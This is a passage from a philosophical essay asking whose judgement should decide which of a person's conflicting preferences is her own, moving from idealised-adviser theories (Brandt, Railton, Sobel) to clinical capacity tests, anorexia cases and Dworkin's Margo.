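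Adrian Piper raises a related objection in *Brandt's Instrumentalism*. Piper argues that Brandt's notion of relevant information is circular because he counts information as relevant only if it affects the desire. Piper imagines someone who wants alcoholic oblivion and reads in a medical journal what drink does to the liver. If the article doesn't change the desire, it isn't relevant by Brandt's definition, so nobody can accuse the drinker of ignoring relevant facts.

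Piper distinguishes two ways of reading the procedure. On the "democratic" reading, which Brandt chose, surviving the procedure makes a desire rational. On the "elite" reading, a desire survives because the person recognises that it is rational. The drinker's craving could count as irrational on the elite reading, but only given an account of which desires deserve to survive, and that account would not be neutral.

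People can also represent the same fact in different ways, with different effects on what they want. Velleman (1988) raised this objection in *Brandt's Definition of Good*, arguing that Brandt gives no reason to think that one way is ideal. Ruth could look at a chart of her sleep or a film of herself at breakfast. She could also picture, just as accurately, an evening that goes from the washing-up straight to bed without a minute to herself. One of these might remove her urge to scroll, while another might strengthen it. We could choose the presentation that leads her to the right conclusion only if we already knew what that conclusion was.

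### Railton's idealised adviser

In "Moral Realism" (1986), Peter Railton replaces the therapy with an imaginary adviser. The adviser to an actual person, *A*, is *A*+, a version of *A* who has complete and vivid knowledge of *A*'s body, mind, history and circumstances, and who makes no mistakes in reasoning about means to ends. Railton asks what *A*+ would want *A* to want if she were about to find herself in *A*'s position. He does not ask what she wants for herself, because someone with such complete knowledge has unusual needs.

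Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves a glass of milk. His adviser, Lonnie-Plus, knows that Lonnie is dehydrated, that milk would make this worse, and that clear fluids would help, so he would want Lonnie to want clear fluids. In Railton's view, the fluids are good for Lonnie because of facts about his body, tastes and surroundings, not because Lonnie-Plus wants him to want them, and the adviser is only a device for picking out those facts.

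Ruth-Plus would know how tired Ruth will be tomorrow, how much the videos soothe her, and how she would feel after a month without them. Railton deliberately describes Ruth-Plus in neutral terms. He allows that some people may be so constituted that they need unappetising things to flourish, and he would rather call such things ugly or immoral than deny that they could be good for anyone.

But nobody can consult Ruth-Plus, and it is unclear how well anyone could predict her advice. Railton admits that giving a person so much information might disturb the interests we want to measure. He also asks whether the description is definite enough to yield answers, and gives two reasons to hope it is. We can often predict how a small change in belief would alter a desire, so we might reach *A*+ through a long series of such changes. And people with similar beliefs tend to have similar desires, so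 fixing all of someone's beliefs might fix most of her desires. Each suggestion depends on what Railton calls a "big 'if'". For instance, the series of changes leads to one answer only if the order in which a person learns things makes no difference to the result.

Lonnie's case is easy because he wants to feel better, and the only question is which drink will help. Ruth's is harder because she has to choose between two things she wants for their own sake. Zhuang (2025), in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, raises this difficulty with the case of David, who is miserable in a foreign city and does not know about a music festival near his apartment. The question is whether his idealised self would want him to go.

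If we can't tell until we know that music is good for David, the account is circular. If we work it out from his present love of music, what is good for him depends on his present state of mind, which Railton wanted to avoid. If we work it out from a love of music that only the idealised David would have, the actual David has no obvious reason to care.

Railton could accept that David's good depends on his present dispositions, since these are facts about him whether or not he is aware of them. That fairly answers what makes music good for David, but it doesn't show how an outsider could discover those dispositions, or how Ruth's assistant could find out what Ruth-Plus would say about the feed.

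### Whether one adviser could compare every life

An adviser with full information would have to know what each possible life is like. In "Full Information Accounts of Well-Being" (1994), David Sobel argues that nobody could assemble all this knowledge. *Against utilitarianism*, Gwern's online summary of the paper and the replies to it, describes three options. If the adviser does not live the lives, she will miss whatever a person can learn only by living them. If she lives them one after another, her memories will change what the later ones are like, and she could not, for instance, experience a sheltered life as a sheltered person does. If she loses her memory before each life, she will end up with verdicts from different points of view and will need some further way to reconcile them.

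Connie Rosati made a similar argument in 1995, which Norlin (1995) reviewed. Some people are sympathetic and attentive to others, and some are resolutely obtuse. To appreciate either life fully, a person normally has to be a certain sort of person already. An adviser who could appreciate both would be so changeable that she would have no personality of her own from which to prefer one. Norlin thinks this shows that such an adviser is hard to imagine, but does not prove that she is impossible.

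Several replies lower the standard. According to Gwern's summary, Stephen Campbell proposes comparing lives in pairs and accepting a rough ranking, much as people rank flavours of ice cream. Anton Tupa denies that the adviser must adopt the point of view of a life to assess it. Mark Murphy observes that a theory requiring less than full information might escape the problem. These replies are reasonable, and they suit Ruth well, because she only has to compare late nights with early ones, both of which she has tried, rather than rank every possible life.

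Rosati's other objection is that a person may not care what her adviser wants. To understand how a tactless woman hurts her friends, the adviser must be able to feel for them. If the woman herself has no such feeling, she may not care about the adviser's wishes, just as someone who hates chocolate need not order chocolate pie because an imaginary chocolate-loving self would want her to. Beaulieu replies in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments* that a person's motives include her ideals about what kind of person to be. If the tactless woman would like to be kinder, that ideal gives her a motive to care what the adviser wants. This answer is convincing when the ideals are her own, but less so for the convert, who got her ideals from her group.

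In *Internal and External Paternalism*, Ben-Moshe (2023) keeps the ideal self close to the actual one by giving it only a better imagination or more coherent judgements. His main case is Mr. R., a 42-year-old man paralysed from the neck down in a riding accident. A few days after the accident, Mr. R. asks the doctors to disconnect his ventilator, although two years earlier he had told his wife that he would never prefer death to life, whatever his physical condition. Ben-Moshe treats the earlier statement as evidence of Mr. R.'s true self, but allows that his ideal self, which he might still become, could judge differently.

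It is hard to say what Mr. R. would choose if he had a better imagination. Two years ago he had only imagined paralysis. Now he knows what the first days are like, but not what his life will be like in a year. The modest standard imposes less on him than full information would, but it may not give him an answer.

### Why improve the judge at all?

David Enoch asked in 2005 why anyone who thinks that a person's attitudes determine what is good for her should want to idealise those attitudes. In a comparison quoted by Gwern, he says we make sure a watch's battery is charged because the time does not depend on what the watch shows. If it did, every reading would be correct and we would have no reason to check the battery. Similarly, if Ruth's approval is what makes a preference her own, it is unclear why better-informed approval should count for more.

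An example from Sobel's *Subjectivism and Idealization* (2009) suggests an answer. A woman desperately wants to marry her high school sweetheart, but they are incompatible and the marriage would be unhappy. She does not want the marriage she would actually get. Facts matter because they show her what she is choosing, as they would for the man who mistook cyanide for medicine.

Requiring full information gives us a good reason to correct Ruth if she believes she will be fine on four hours' sleep. But if she understands exactly what she would gain and lose from three more hours, and still wants the next video, she has made no factual mistake. The requirement is therefore neutral, and a modest version of it can be tested in other cases, but it cannot decide between two well-informed verdicts.

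### Responsiveness to reasons

A person can know a fact without seeing what it gives them reason to do. Shemmer (2011) reports in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires* that James Griffin held that it is reasonable to desire only what is good. On this approach, a competent judge is someone whose desires and judgements respond to reasons.

John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza gave the best-known account of this ability in *Responsibility and Control* (1998). They were asking when people are morally responsible for what they do, so using their account to certify a judge extends it beyond its purpose. They require that the process behind an action be the agent's own and that it be moderately responsive to reasons. This has two parts:

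- The process must be regularly receptive to reasons, including some moral ones. The person would recognise a range of reasons in a pattern that other people could understand and that has some basis in reality.
- The process must be at least weakly reactive to reasons. In some possible situation where there was sufficient reason to act differently, it would lead the person to act differently for that reason.

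Ruth would put the phone down if the smoke alarm went off, so her scrolling is weakly reactive to reasons. To see whether she is receptive to them, we could ask what else she would count as a reason to stop. She might say that a £50 fine would be enough, and so would a £100 fine. If she said that £50 would be enough but £100 would not, her answers would make no sense together, and we would doubt that she was weighing reasons at all. Observers can make this check without deciding when she ought to sleep, and can repeat it with decisions about food or money.

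Both of Ruth's verdicts are likely to meet Fischer and Ravizza's standard. On Sunday she treats her children's mornings as a reason to stop, and at one in the morning she treats the lack of any other free time as a reason to go on. Both patterns make sense and would shift if the facts changed. Fischer and Ravizza deliberately set a low standard because people can be responsible for acting badly, and people who act badly are often weak-willed or mistaken. A standard suited to blame is too weak for deciding which of Ruth's judgements to trust.

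We could adopt a stricter standard, such as "orthonomy", or right rule, which Philip Pettit and Michael Smith contrast with self-rule and O'Shea discusses in *Autonomy and Orthonomy*. In its narrow form, orthonomy requires a person's desires to match in strength the values she arrives at in deliberation. Ruth fails to meet this standard if she concludes on Sunday that her mornings matter more than the videos but watches them every night anyway. This explains what goes wrong at night if her Sunday conclusion is sound, but it doesn't show that the conclusion is sound. The broad form also requires her deliberation to respond to reasons.

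According to O'Shea, these criteria are too weak if a person's own values and desires determine what counts as correct. If something else determines it, someone has to say what the good reasons are. We would then have to decide how strong a reason tomorrow morning is for Ruth to stop before we could call her judgement responsive, but that is the question she was supposed to answer.

Christman objects that a person who must answer to objective reasons is no longer governing herself, and his historical account of autonomy avoids them. O'Shea replies that accounts like Christman's also contain standards the person did not choose. Many of these accounts require her to understand relevant information, and Christman's excludes plainly inconsistent desires, even though someone might reject consistency as a rule for her own thinking. O'Shea also argues that recognising a reason differs from obeying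 another person, because the ability to respond to reasons is part of who we are.

O'Shea is right that every account of good judgement needs some standards. But he aims to describe an ideal of character that people can approach by degrees. Such an ideal can be more demanding than a test for whose approval counts, which ordinary people must be able to pass.

### Normative competence

Susan Wolf was more open about building in values. In "Sanity and the Metaphysics of Responsibility" (1987), she imagines JoJo, the favourite son of a sadistic dictator, who grows up at his father's side and comes to share all his values. As an adult, JoJo has people imprisoned or tortured on a whim. He acts without compulsion, and on reflection he wholeheartedly approves of his desires. Wolf denies that he is fully responsible, because his upbringing has left him unable to see that what he does is wrong.

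Wolf concludes that a responsible person must be sane in a special sense, which includes the ability to know what one is doing and the ability to recognise and appreciate values. Philosophers call the second ability normative competence. In *Freedom Within Reason* (1990), she describes the freedom that responsibility requires as the ability to act in accordance with "the True and the Good".

The normative competence condition refers to the good, but it does not require a competent person to be right every time. Someone who can generally recognise cruelty may still fail to notice that a particular joke is cruel. We can therefore partly test a person's competence on cases other than the one in dispute. JoJo's blindness shows in how he treats servants, prisoners and strangers, so we need not rely on his view of any one disputed punishment. The test does assume some values, but nearly everyone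 would agree on them.

Ruth would easily pass a test designed to catch JoJo. She loves her children, keeps her promises and is sorry when she snaps at people, and she has these abilities both on Sunday and at one in the morning. For normative competence to settle the question about the feed, we would have to add an ability to appreciate the value of rest, or of being alert with one's children, compared with the value of an idle hour alone. Someone who ranked the idle hour higher would then lack competence, so we would be choosing the judge based on her verdict.

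The convert's group could also claim that only its members can appreciate the good. To rebut this, Wolf would first have to settle what the good is.

### Normal human functioning

The last candidate is the set of abilities people need to function effectively, which is the standard Williams used to distinguish Susan from the convert. To serve as a general specification, it needs an account of what functioning effectively involves, so his doubts about Aristotle, biology and psychology bear on it too.

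Aristotle thought that each kind of thing has an ideal way of functioning, and that in human beings the virtues fit together into a harmonious self. If he were right, his account would settle the question, because we could say that Ruth functions well when her habits suit such a life. But Williams saw no reason to believe that nature fixes a single best form of life. He thought any account of human nature would be compatible with many kinds of ethical life, unless the account was already an ethical theory.

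Evolutionary biology is neutral about how Ruth should live, but it deals with fitness, which has no bearing on how well she judges her late nights. Williams points out that, contrary to what people sometimes suppose, it does not even imply that people should be ruthless, because a population in which everyone always fought would not be evolutionarily stable, as the biologist John Maynard Smith showed.

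Psychology is closer to the question, but Williams objects to defining a healthy mind as one without inner conflict, because the best way to integrate some people would be to make them more ruthless. The quickest way to end Ruth's conflict might be to stop her minding about the mornings. He adds that conflict can be the right response to a difficult situation, and that creative work often comes from people who have developed some powers out of proportion to the rest. A novelist who writes until four every morning may be unbalanced by ordinary standards and still be an excellent judge of how to spend her nights.

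Well-being also does not reliably go with decency. Williams observes that many people are horrible because they are miserable, but that some generous people are miserable too, and a few horrible people thrive by any standard of "the bright eye and the gleaming coat". So a definition of health will favour good values only if it already contains them, as the therapist's idea of a healthy mind does.

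These objections are strong against any attempt to derive a way of life from human nature, but weaker against a short list of abilities that a person needs to judge anything at all. She has to remember what happened, understand what is likely to happen next, hold more than one option in mind, and change her view when the evidence changes. She also needs some values to judge by, though the list does not require any particular ones. Williams compares how people acquire ethical dispositions to how they acquire language. Children have an innate capacity for language, but each learns a particular one, and nobody thinks a child has to learn French to function normally.

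Suppose Ruth makes forty predictions in a month, half at 1 a.m. and half at 10 a.m. She predicts how long a report will take her, whether a friend will ring, and whether she will feel like swimming on Saturday, but nothing about her phone. If she gets nine out of twenty right at night and sixteen out of twenty in the morning, we have some evidence that she predicts less well at night. Her assistant would then have a reason to discount her late-night claim that she will be fine tomorrow. The test is neutral, because a person who loved late nights could agree to it in advance, and it doesn't rely on her judgments about the feed.

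Comparing the accuracy of her predictions settles the case only because her night-time judgement rests on one. Imagine that she gets sixteen out of twenty predictions right at both times. At one in the morning she knows how tired she will be and how likely she is to snap at her daughter, and she still thinks the next hour is worth it. On Sunday she accepts the same facts and disagrees. Nothing on the short list of abilities favours her Sunday judgement. If we counted caring as much about tomorrow as about tonight as part of normal functioning, many ordinary adults would fail the standard, and we would be deciding the case by stating how she ought to weigh her mornings.

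So the functioning account can disqualify some judges, including Susan in her despair if her expectations are wrong on every subject. It gives little guidance when competent judgements differ about what matters, and it can give more only by assuming some values.

### A few general values, openly stated

A defender of the endorsement test might accept this and reply that some values do no harm. Even Brandt, who tried to keep values out, relied on several. Piper notes that Brandt's procedure ranks thinking above intuition and emotion, and self-scrutiny above spontaneous self-expression. Piper does not object, because people could not reason with each other without some commitment of this kind. On this view, a specification may include values if they are few, general and openly stated.

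Simple probability shows when built-in values do damage. Suppose that whether a preference is Ruth's own is a fact for which her approval can be evidence. Let *H* be the hypothesis that the wish to be asleep by eleven is her own, *F* the finding that she is fit to judge, and *A* her approval of the wish. By Bayes' theorem, her approval multiplies the odds in favour of *H* by

P(*A* | *H*, *F*) / P(*A* | not-*H*, *F*).

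If fit judges approve of such a wish 80 percent of the time when it is their own and 20 percent of the time when it is not, the ratio is 4. Ruth's approval should then raise someone's confidence that the wish is hers from 50 to 80 percent. But if we call Ruth fit only when she approves of early nights, both probabilities are 1, the ratio is 1, and her approval should leave that confidence unchanged.

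A requirement on the judge can also make the test partly circular. Suppose we require a fit judge to have a cautious temperament, and cautious people tend to approve of early nights whether or not the wish is their own. If the two probabilities become 95 and 80 percent, the ratio is about 1.2, and even odds rise only to about 54 percent. Requiring caution has then removed most of the information in Ruth's answer.

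A theorist who thinks that a person's approval makes a preference her own will not use the formula, since there is then no separate fact to find out. The same built-in value would still cause trouble, because the theorist's choice of value would then be a large part of what makes the preference the person's own.

This suggests that the built-in values should leave both answers open on the preference in dispute, which is a better condition than one based on how many values there are or how general they are. "A competent adult leads a balanced life" contains one very general, openly stated value, but someone who dislikes phones would use it to settle Ruth's case at once. "A competent judge predicts her own moods better than chance, remembers her promises, considers what she would lose, and revises her view when the evidence changes" contains four requirements, but people who meet all of them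 could approve or disapprove of late nights.

Whether they do depends on the preference. A specification that requires a judge to value careful reflection leaves open when Ruth should go to bed, but not whether she should live more spontaneously, since anyone who passes has already shown a taste for reflection. Finding out whether Ruth's impulsiveness was truly her own would require another way to qualify her as a judge.

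Stating the values openly has a different benefit, since Ruth can then object to them. Ben-Moshe holds that interfering with someone for her own good is easier to justify if she could come to recognise the standard behind it by deliberating from her own point of view. Ruth could probably come to recognise accurate prediction as such a standard, since she is annoyed when she means to watch for ten minutes and finds it is two o'clock. It is much less likely that she could come to recognise a rule that her time alone counts for nothing.

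Even with an open and modest list of values, Ruth will sometimes reach two conflicting verdicts, both of them competent. If she predicts equally well at one in the morning and on Sunday, and still disagrees with herself about what the nights are worth, both preferences may be hers. She will then have to choose between them, because a description of her abilities doesn't determine which one to follow.

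## What capacity tests in medicine and law show

Doctors and judges regularly have to decide, often within days, whether a patient is fit to refuse treatment. They ask whether she has decision-making capacity, the ability a person needs before others must accept her decision about her own treatment. The tests they use are meant to assess her judgement without assessing the conclusion she reaches.

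Boyle, in *Is the Wisdom of a Person's Decision Relevant to Their Capacity*, distinguishes three kinds of capacity test. Status tests are based on whether a person has a mental illness or disability, outcome tests on whether her decision is a good one, and functional tests on how she makes it. In 1995 the Law Commission for England and Wales complained that the outcome approach "penalises individuality and demands conformity", and the law settled on a functional test.

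In *Re C*, for example, a case reported a year earlier, a detained patient with schizophrenia refused to let surgeons amputate his gangrenous foot. The judge asked whether the patient, C, could take in and retain the information about the treatment, believe it, and weigh it. He decided that C could, so the refusal stood regardless of what anyone else thought of it.

### The four abilities and the Mental Capacity Act

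In the United States, most clinicians follow a model that Paul Appelbaum and Thomas Grisso set out in *Assessing patients' capacities to consent to treatment* (1988). It requires four abilities, which C's case can illustrate:

- Understanding: C can explain what an amputation involves and what gangrene may do.
- Appreciation: he accepts that this applies to his own foot.
- Reasoning: he can compare the options and their consequences.
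- Expressing a choice: he can say what he has decided.

This list does not mention whether C ought to keep his foot.

Under the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, which applies in England and Wales, a person is unable to make a decision for himself if he cannot understand the relevant information, retain it, use or weigh it, or communicate his decision. Any one of these failures is enough, but it must result from an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain. The test concerns one decision at one time, so someone may be able to choose where to live but not whether to have surgery.

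The Act's opening principles protect people from hasty findings of incapacity. A person must be presumed to have capacity until it is shown that he lacks it, and all practicable steps must be taken to help him decide before he is treated as unable to. He may not be treated as unable to decide "merely because he makes an unwise decision".

The Act sets a minimum standard for controlling one's own life. Ruth would almost certainly meet it both at one in the morning and on Sunday, so it gives no basis for ranking one of her two verdicts above the other.

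### Measuring the abilities

The MacArthur Treatment Competence Study was the largest early attempt to measure these abilities. Grisso and Appelbaum (1995), in *The MacArthur Treatment Competence Study. III*, compared 75 hospital patients with schizophrenia, 92 with major depression and 82 with heart disease. They matched each patient with someone from the community without the illness who was of the same sex and race and similar in age, education and occupation.

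To test understanding, interviewers read out information about a disorder and its treatments, then asked participants to explain it in their own words. To test reasoning, they asked participants to recommend a treatment for an imaginary patient and explain why. Participants earned credit for steps such as seeking more information, considering consequences and comparing options, whichever treatment they chose. To test appreciation, the researchers asked patients how far they agreed with statements about their own disorder and the value of treating it.

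The researchers classed a score for understanding or reasoning as impaired if fewer than 5 percent of any community group scored that low. They set a separate, very strict cut-off for appreciation.

| Group | Impaired understanding | Impaired appreciation | Impaired reasoning | Adequate on every measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schizophrenia | 28.0% | 22.6% | 24.0% | 48.1% |
| Depression | 5.4% | 11.9% | 7.6% | 76.1% |
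| Heart disease | 7.3% | 2.4% | 0% | 87.8% |
| Community | 2.4% | not tested | 2.0% | 96.0% |

Nearly half of the patients with schizophrenia did adequately on every measure, so a diagnosis is a poor substitute for testing the person. Many patients were impaired on one measure but not on another. Appreciation scores had little connection with the other scores, which suggests that a patient can understand and reason well and still deny that any of the information applies to her. Some patients did poorly partly because of how the information was explained. When interviewers presented it one part at a time, the average understanding score in the schizophrenia group rose from 4.7 to 6.2 out of 10.

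These figures probably understate the problem, because doctors kept the researchers away from some of the most disturbed patients. Grisso and Appelbaum also warn that a low score is not a finding of legal incompetence. Their cut-offs reflect how rare a score is, so someone still has to decide how much ability a decision requires by weighing the harm of overruling competent patients against the harm of abandoning incompetent ones.

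The content of a decision also affects who gets tested, even when the test itself is neutral between consent and refusal. Grisso and Appelbaum report that clinicians tend to question a patient's competence only when she refuses what they recommend, and that about 7 percent of psychiatric inpatients refuse treatment. Suppose that 250 of 1,000 inpatients are impaired and 70 refuse. Even if all 70 are impaired, the other 180 impaired patients accept treatment, and probably nobody checks whether they are competent to do so.

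The research instruments were too long for ordinary hospital use, so Grisso and Appelbaum helped to develop a shorter interview about the patient's own condition, the MacArthur Competence Assessment Tool for Treatment. Its developers tested it on 40 patients recently hospitalised with schizophrenia or a related disorder and 40 matched people from the community (*The MacCAT-T*, 1997). Raters largely agreed on the scores, and the patients did significantly worse overall. By contrast, clinicians who rely on a general psychiatric interview often disagree with each other and tend to overestimate capacity, according to *Assessment of mental capacity to consent to treatment in anorexia*.

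Agreement between raters shows that they are applying the same standard. It does not show that the standard covers everything a competent judge needs.

### Belief, weight and relevant information

Appreciation is the hardest ability to test without judging a patient's values. The MacArthur researchers tried to limit it to matters of fact. A patient scored low only if she denied symptoms that her doctors had documented, or insisted that treatment could not help even after the interviewer posed a hypothetical that removed her reason for thinking so. Depressed patients who dismissed treatment most often said they were too sick for anything to work. Like Susan's despair about the future, this is a prediction that evidence can count against.

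But suppose a patient agrees that a drug would stop her mood swings and refuses it because she prefers her life with them. She has made no mistake about her illness or the drug. An assessor who says she fails to appreciate the benefit is really saying she ought to care about it more.

The English requirement to "use or weigh" information raises the same difficulty, since the Act does not specify how much weight any consideration deserves. An assessor who thinks survival deserves great weight may conclude that a patient who gives it little weight is unable to weigh it.

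Courts can also make the test harder by adding to the information a patient must understand. Black, Forsberg and Skelton, in *Transformative Choice and Decision-Making Capacity*, examine three cases from the 1990s in which Jehovah's Witnesses under sixteen refused blood transfusions that would have saved their lives. One, E, discussed his likely death calmly and with what the judge called obvious intelligence. The judge still found that he lacked capacity, because he did not grasp the pain and fear ahead of him or how he would feel watching his family's distress. All three young people lost their cases. In the leading cases involving adults, courts have not required patients to know what dying will feel like.

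Few people of any age know what dying will feel like, so a court that requires this knowledge can find almost anyone incapable. There may still be good reasons to protect adolescents more than adults.

Judges disagree about whether an unwise decision can be evidence of incapacity. In 1992 Lord Donaldson said that an unusual choice may "tip the balance" when there are other reasons to doubt a patient's capacity, and in 1997 the Court of Appeal said that irrationality might be a symptom or evidence of incompetence. But in 2015 MacDonald J held that the outcome of a decision is not relevant to capacity. Boyle argues that the earlier decisions still stand, and that courts should manage how they consider outcomes because they cannot avoid considering them.

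The word "merely" in the Act leaves room for Boyle's reading. If confused people refuse simple, lifesaving treatment more often than clear-headed people do, a refusal is some evidence of confusion. However, a court that has used the refusal as evidence against the patient's judgement cannot then cite her poor judgement as an independent reason to think the refusal mistaken, because that would count the same fact twice.

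### Anorexia

People with anorexia nervosa fear gaining weight and restrict what they eat, sometimes until they are close to starving. Jacinta Tan, Tony Hope and Anne Stewart interviewed young women with anorexia about refusing treatment and gave them the MacCAT-T. The interviews suggested that the illness had affected both how the women thought and what they valued. Tan and her colleagues concluded that anorexia may compromise competence in ways the tool does not capture. *But I Don't Feel It*, a commentary on this work, calls the finding interesting because in studies of dementia, depression and schizophrenia the MacCAT-T had identified more patients as impaired than clinical judgement had.

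According to *Deep Brain Stimulation in Anorexia Nervosa*, research suggests that some patients come to value being thin more than life. Nadia, a hypothetical patient of this kind, can state her risk of dying, accepts that it applies to her, compares tube feeding with no feeding, and says she would rather die than gain weight. On any natural reading, she has all four abilities.

Other patients refuse for reasons that a neutral test could detect. *Ethical issues related to restrictive practices for anorexia nervosa in young people*, a 2026 review, describes the argument that patients may be clear that they do not want to die but fail to see that death could be near. *First, do no harm* says that patients can often recite the risks and benefits without appreciating that these apply to them. Nadia has neither of these failures, which an assessor can identify without taking a view on how much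 thinness matters.

Professionals disagree about whether such patients have capacity. *Psychiatrists' attitudes towards autonomy, best interests and compulsory treatment in anorexia nervosa* reports a survey that included an invented patient, Mandy, who could understand the risks intellectually. About 72 percent of the psychiatrists agreed, at least slightly, that having anorexia almost certainly compromised her competence to refuse treatment. Takimoto (2022), in *Key components of the mental capacity assessment of patients with anorexia nervosa*, presented a case to physicians who treat eating disorders. Only 23 percent in Japan, 32 percent in the United Kingdom and 35 percent in the United States said that patients with anorexia lack capacity. Those physicians placed significantly more emphasis than the others on values they considered part of the illness.

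Assessments of actual patients do not support a blanket presumption for or against capacity. *Eating disorders and palliative care specialists require definitional consensus and clinical guidance* cites work by Elzakkers and colleagues on 70 women who had been ill for almost nine years on average. Clinicians judged that 46 had full capacity and 24 had diminished capacity. The MacCAT-T put the figures at 43 and 25. These similar totals do not refute Tan and her colleagues, because both the clinicians and the tool could have overlooked patients like Nadia.

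*A lived experience response to the proposed diagnosis of terminal anorexia nervosa* reports the criticism that it is circular to treat anorexia itself as proof that a patient cannot judge. If refusing food is a symptom of anorexia, and having anorexia proves incapacity, then no patient with the diagnosis, including Nadia, could refuse food competently, however well she reasoned.

Williams's requirement that an incapacity be general avoids the circularity for some patients. Starvation affects the brain, so it might impair Nadia's concentration or make her thinking rigid in matters unrelated to food. Observers could look for these effects in how she follows a film or plans a journey. If they find them, they have a reason to doubt her refusal that does not depend on disliking it. If she judges everything else well, Williams's requirement gives them no reason to discount her ranking of thinness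 above life.

Many people will find that unacceptable, and courts have gone further. Watkins discusses a 2020 case, *Northamptonshire Healthcare NHS Foundation Trust v AB*, in which the judge described a woman with anorexia as intelligent and articulate but held that she lacked capacity to decide about tube feeding. A doctor might add that Nadia would probably be grateful for treatment once she had recovered. But under Williams's condition, her gratitude counts only if she had a general incapacity, which is the point in dispute.

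### Whether a test can stay neutral

Hass (2022) argues in *The values and rules of capacity assessments* that no capacity test can be neutral about values. People adopt a procedure because they value something, such as protecting patients' autonomy. A rule requiring assessors to ignore a patient's values is therefore itself based on values.

This is true, but it isn't enough to support Hass's conclusion. A football referee may enforce the rules because she values fair play and still be neutral about which team wins. Similarly, a capacity test can rest on the value of autonomy without favouring either consent or refusal.

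Hass's examples are more troubling. In one, a patient with severe, lifelong but treatable depression refuses treatment for an early cancer because death will bring relief from the depression. The psychiatrist Scott Kim had proposed discounting a decision if it comes from a pathology and conflicts with the patient's own values. But this patient has been depressed for so long that the refusal may not conflict with the patient's values. Hass adds that consistency with past choices can also mislead. If a man with alcohol use disorder refuses rehabilitation for years and then accepts it after nearly dying, his acceptance is out of character, but it may be the clearest judgement he has made.

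Hass proposes that assessors openly favour some outcomes by testing for serious prudential mistakes, a concept from the philosopher Jennifer Hawkins. Such a mistake is practically irreversible and leaves the patient much worse off than she would have been if she had taken another course easily open to her. Hawkins would find that a patient lacks capacity only when there is good evidence of such a mistake and the patient has a condition known to make such mistakes more likely. The second requirement protects healthy people with unusual values.

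This approach might well save Nadia and the patient with cancer. But assessors need a view of what is good for the patient before they can identify a prudential mistake. They may be right to intervene, but the circularity objection then applies to any appeal to the patient's approval.

*The ability to value* (Harcarik, Kim and Millum, 2024) proposes adding a fifth ability to the usual four, to bring values into the test without judging their content. A patient must have values, be able to access them, reason with them about what to do, and be moved to act on the result. A severely depressed patient who does not care whether she lives or dies may have no relevant values. A patient who wants treatment but is terrified of needles may lose access to his other values at the sight of the syringe. Another patient, who has schizophrenia, agrees to a pacemaker whenever a reassuring senior cardiologist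 asks but refuses whenever a younger colleague comes to take him to the operating room, so his values never produce a stable decision.

Harcarik and colleagues would find incapacity only if the impairment was substantial and resulted from a dysfunction of the mind or brain. They require dysfunction mainly to guard against clinicians who mistake unusual values for an inability to value. Their proposal improves on the four-abilities test because assessors can recognise the pacemaker patient's problem whether or not they think he should have the operation.

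It helps with Nadia only if her illness has cut her off from other things she values. For example, she might care deeply about her sister but be unable to think about her when somebody offers her food. If she has thought about her sister and still puts thinness first, she still seems able to value things. An assessor would then have to object to the value itself to disqualify her.

### Which Margo decides

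Anyone applying a test of abilities must also decide whose abilities to test, and in a dispute over dementia that choice can determine the result. Margo, whom Ronald Dworkin discusses in *Life's Dominion*, was a real person with Alzheimer's disease. Andrew Firlik met her when he was a medical student. She painted the same picture every day, read her mystery novel in no apparent order and did not seem to remember people's names. Firlik thought she was one of the happiest people he had ever known.

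Dworkin asked readers to imagine that Margo had earlier signed an advance directive, a document giving instructions about a person's future medical care. In it, she asked not to receive lifesaving treatment if she developed dementia. Suppose she now catches pneumonia, which antibiotics would cure.

The present Margo probably cannot weigh the relevant information, so under the Mental Capacity Act she would lack capacity to decide about the antibiotics. The Act then requires whoever assesses her best interests to consider both her past and her present wishes, and in particular anything she wrote while she had capacity, but it does not specify which should prevail. It deals separately with formal advance decisions to refuse treatment.

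Dworkin held that Margo's doctors should follow the directive. He thought we respect people's autonomy to protect their ability to live by their own sense of what matters, and that Margo last used this ability when she signed it. He also thought treatment would go against her critical interests, because those concern her life as a whole and she can no longer form a view about that. On this view, her happiness matters, but it is not a judgement that could replace her earlier one.

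The philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska replies that people with dementia may still be able to value things, even if they cannot survey their whole lives. Someone who values an activity, rather than merely wanting it, thinks she is right to care about it, would think less of herself if she neglected it, and cares about more than the experience it gives her. If Margo feels this way about her painting, she has a view of her own that deserves respect, though she may need help to act on it. Firlik's description does not show whether Margo feels this way.

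Carter argues in *Advance Directives* (2022) that Margo's present preferences are authentic and can override the directive. Carter adapts Christman's idea that a preference is a person's own if she would not feel deeply alienated from it on reflection. Margo cannot reflect in this way, so someone else must do it for her, using evidence from her behaviour and settled moods.

The decision-maker could imagine what Margo would have thought before her illness, or what the present Margo would think if she regained the ability to reflect. Carter chooses the second, partly because the earlier Margo did not know what living with dementia would be like. The present Margo is contented every day and would be unlikely to disown her contentment, so she should have the antibiotics.

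Carter would still follow some advance directives. Suppose Margo had also refused resuscitation, saying she did not want broken ribs for a very small chance of survival. Nothing in her present behaviour suggests that she has changed her mind about pain, so her doctors should respect that refusal.

Carter recognises the objection that, if Margo regained the ability to reflect, she might worry about how dementia affects the shape of her life, as she did when she signed. Carter answers that there is no evidence she has such worries now and that, because her dementia is permanent, she never will. By contrast, an alcoholic's craving passes, so it makes sense to ask what he would want without it.

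This answer protects Carter's conclusion but weakens the test. If the reflective Margo can have only the concerns that the present Margo has, reflection can only confirm what she already feels. If a change is permanent, the changed person will live with the decision, but that doesn't mean she judges well. The answer's reasoning would also require us to assess the convert's preferences from the outlook the group gave her if her brainwashing were irreversible.

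Carter may still be right about the antibiotics. The present Margo enjoys her life and is the one who would lose it, which is a strong reason to treat her. But that reason is based on her welfare, and it would be just as strong if she had never been able to endorse anything.

### Observers and the true self

When a decision-maker reflects on Margo's behalf, the result may depend a good deal on the decision-maker's own values. George Newman, Paul Bloom and Joshua Knobe tested this kind of influence in *Value Judgments and the True Self* (2014). They gave participants short descriptions of people and asked how far each person's behaviour reflected their true self, or who they really are deep down. In the first study, participants were more likely to see the true self in behaviour they considered morally good than in behaviour they considered bad.

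That result alone might reflect a shared and correct belief that most people are good at heart. The second study therefore compared participants with different moral values, and found that those values influenced what they took another person's true self to be. The third study tested whether people simply identify the true self with feelings rather than beliefs. The preference for good behaviour appeared whether a feeling or a belief caused that behaviour.

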